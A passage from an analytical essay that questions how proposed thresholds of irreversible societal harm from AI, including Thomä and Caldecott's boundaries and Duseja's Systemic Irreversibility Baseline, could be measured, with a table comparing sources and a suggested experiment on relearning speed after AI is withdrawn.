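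In the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's press release, *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026), Thomä says that regulation and strong institutions can push the boundaries outwards. This is plausible, and lakes behave similarly, since changing *b* moves both thresholds. But for a lake, the equation gives the size of the shift. Without a comparable rule for society, almost any outcome would fit the theory. If a country used a great deal of AI and remained stable, one could always say that its boundary had moved.

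Thomä contrasts this with climate change, where he considers the physical thresholds relatively clear. Estimates of the threshold for the Greenland ice sheet range from 1.7 to 3.4 °C, which suggests that the contrast is smaller than he implies. Still, climate scientists can compare their models with measurements of real ice.

The report is more useful where it describes features that someone could check. One boundary concerns AI systems that nobody can recall or switch off, such as agents running on a blockchain with no central point of control. An engineer can check whether a system has an off switch without knowing any threshold for society as a whole.

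Duseja (2026), in *Beyond Remediation*, proposes a different kind of limit, the Systemic Irreversibility Baseline. It is meant to identify harms that regulators should prevent because they could not repair them afterwards. Duseja calls a harm effectively irreversible if restoring "functional equivalence" is not feasible within a period relevant to governance. The response then depends on the type of harm:

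- Regulators would handle repairable harms with ordinary remedies.
- Developers would be strictly liable (liable even without fault) for irreversible harms that remain local.
- For irreversible harms that spread through society, developers would have to build in safeguards such as human oversight and records of where content came from.
- Governments would deal with job losses through economic policy, since replacing labour is what the technology is for.

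Officials could use this approach without knowing an exact return threshold, but they would have to judge in advance whether a harm could be repaired, which is the hardest part. Duseja's examples are misinformation, defamation and job losses from automation. The history of European unemployment shows how easily people can mistake a very slow recovery for a permanent change. That judgment also depends on the period chosen, as it does in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's definitions, so two regulators could classify the same harm differently even if they agreed on all the facts.

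### Has anyone measured a threshold for AI?

None of the proposed thresholds for AI comes from observing a society, a profession or even a single firm as it tipped and returned:

| Source | What would cross the threshold | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomä and Caldecott | The scale or nature of AI use | None yet | Workshops, interviews and existing research |
| Duseja | A harm that nobody can repair in time | None, since it is a yes-or-no judgement | Comparison of regulations and existing research |
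| Park and colleagues | AI's performance compared with an expert's | About 85% | Simulation |
| Lambiotte | The value of AI-assisted work | 1 to tip, 0.32 to return | Model with illustrative settings |

Only Lambiotte gives a number for the return, and it depends on an assumed speed of relearning.

Researchers could measure that speed. An employer could withdraw AI from randomly chosen teams for a few weeks, record how quickly their unaided work improved, and repeat the test each year. If recovery took longer every time, the employer would have a reason to increase practice, even without knowing where the threshold was. As with the yeast, a longer withdrawal would reveal more but do more harm. The test would not detect problems that arise only when everyone depends on AI, such as a shortage of people able to teach the old skills. Researchers could study those problems in places where an entire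 profession has lost its tools for a time, for example after a long cyberattack.
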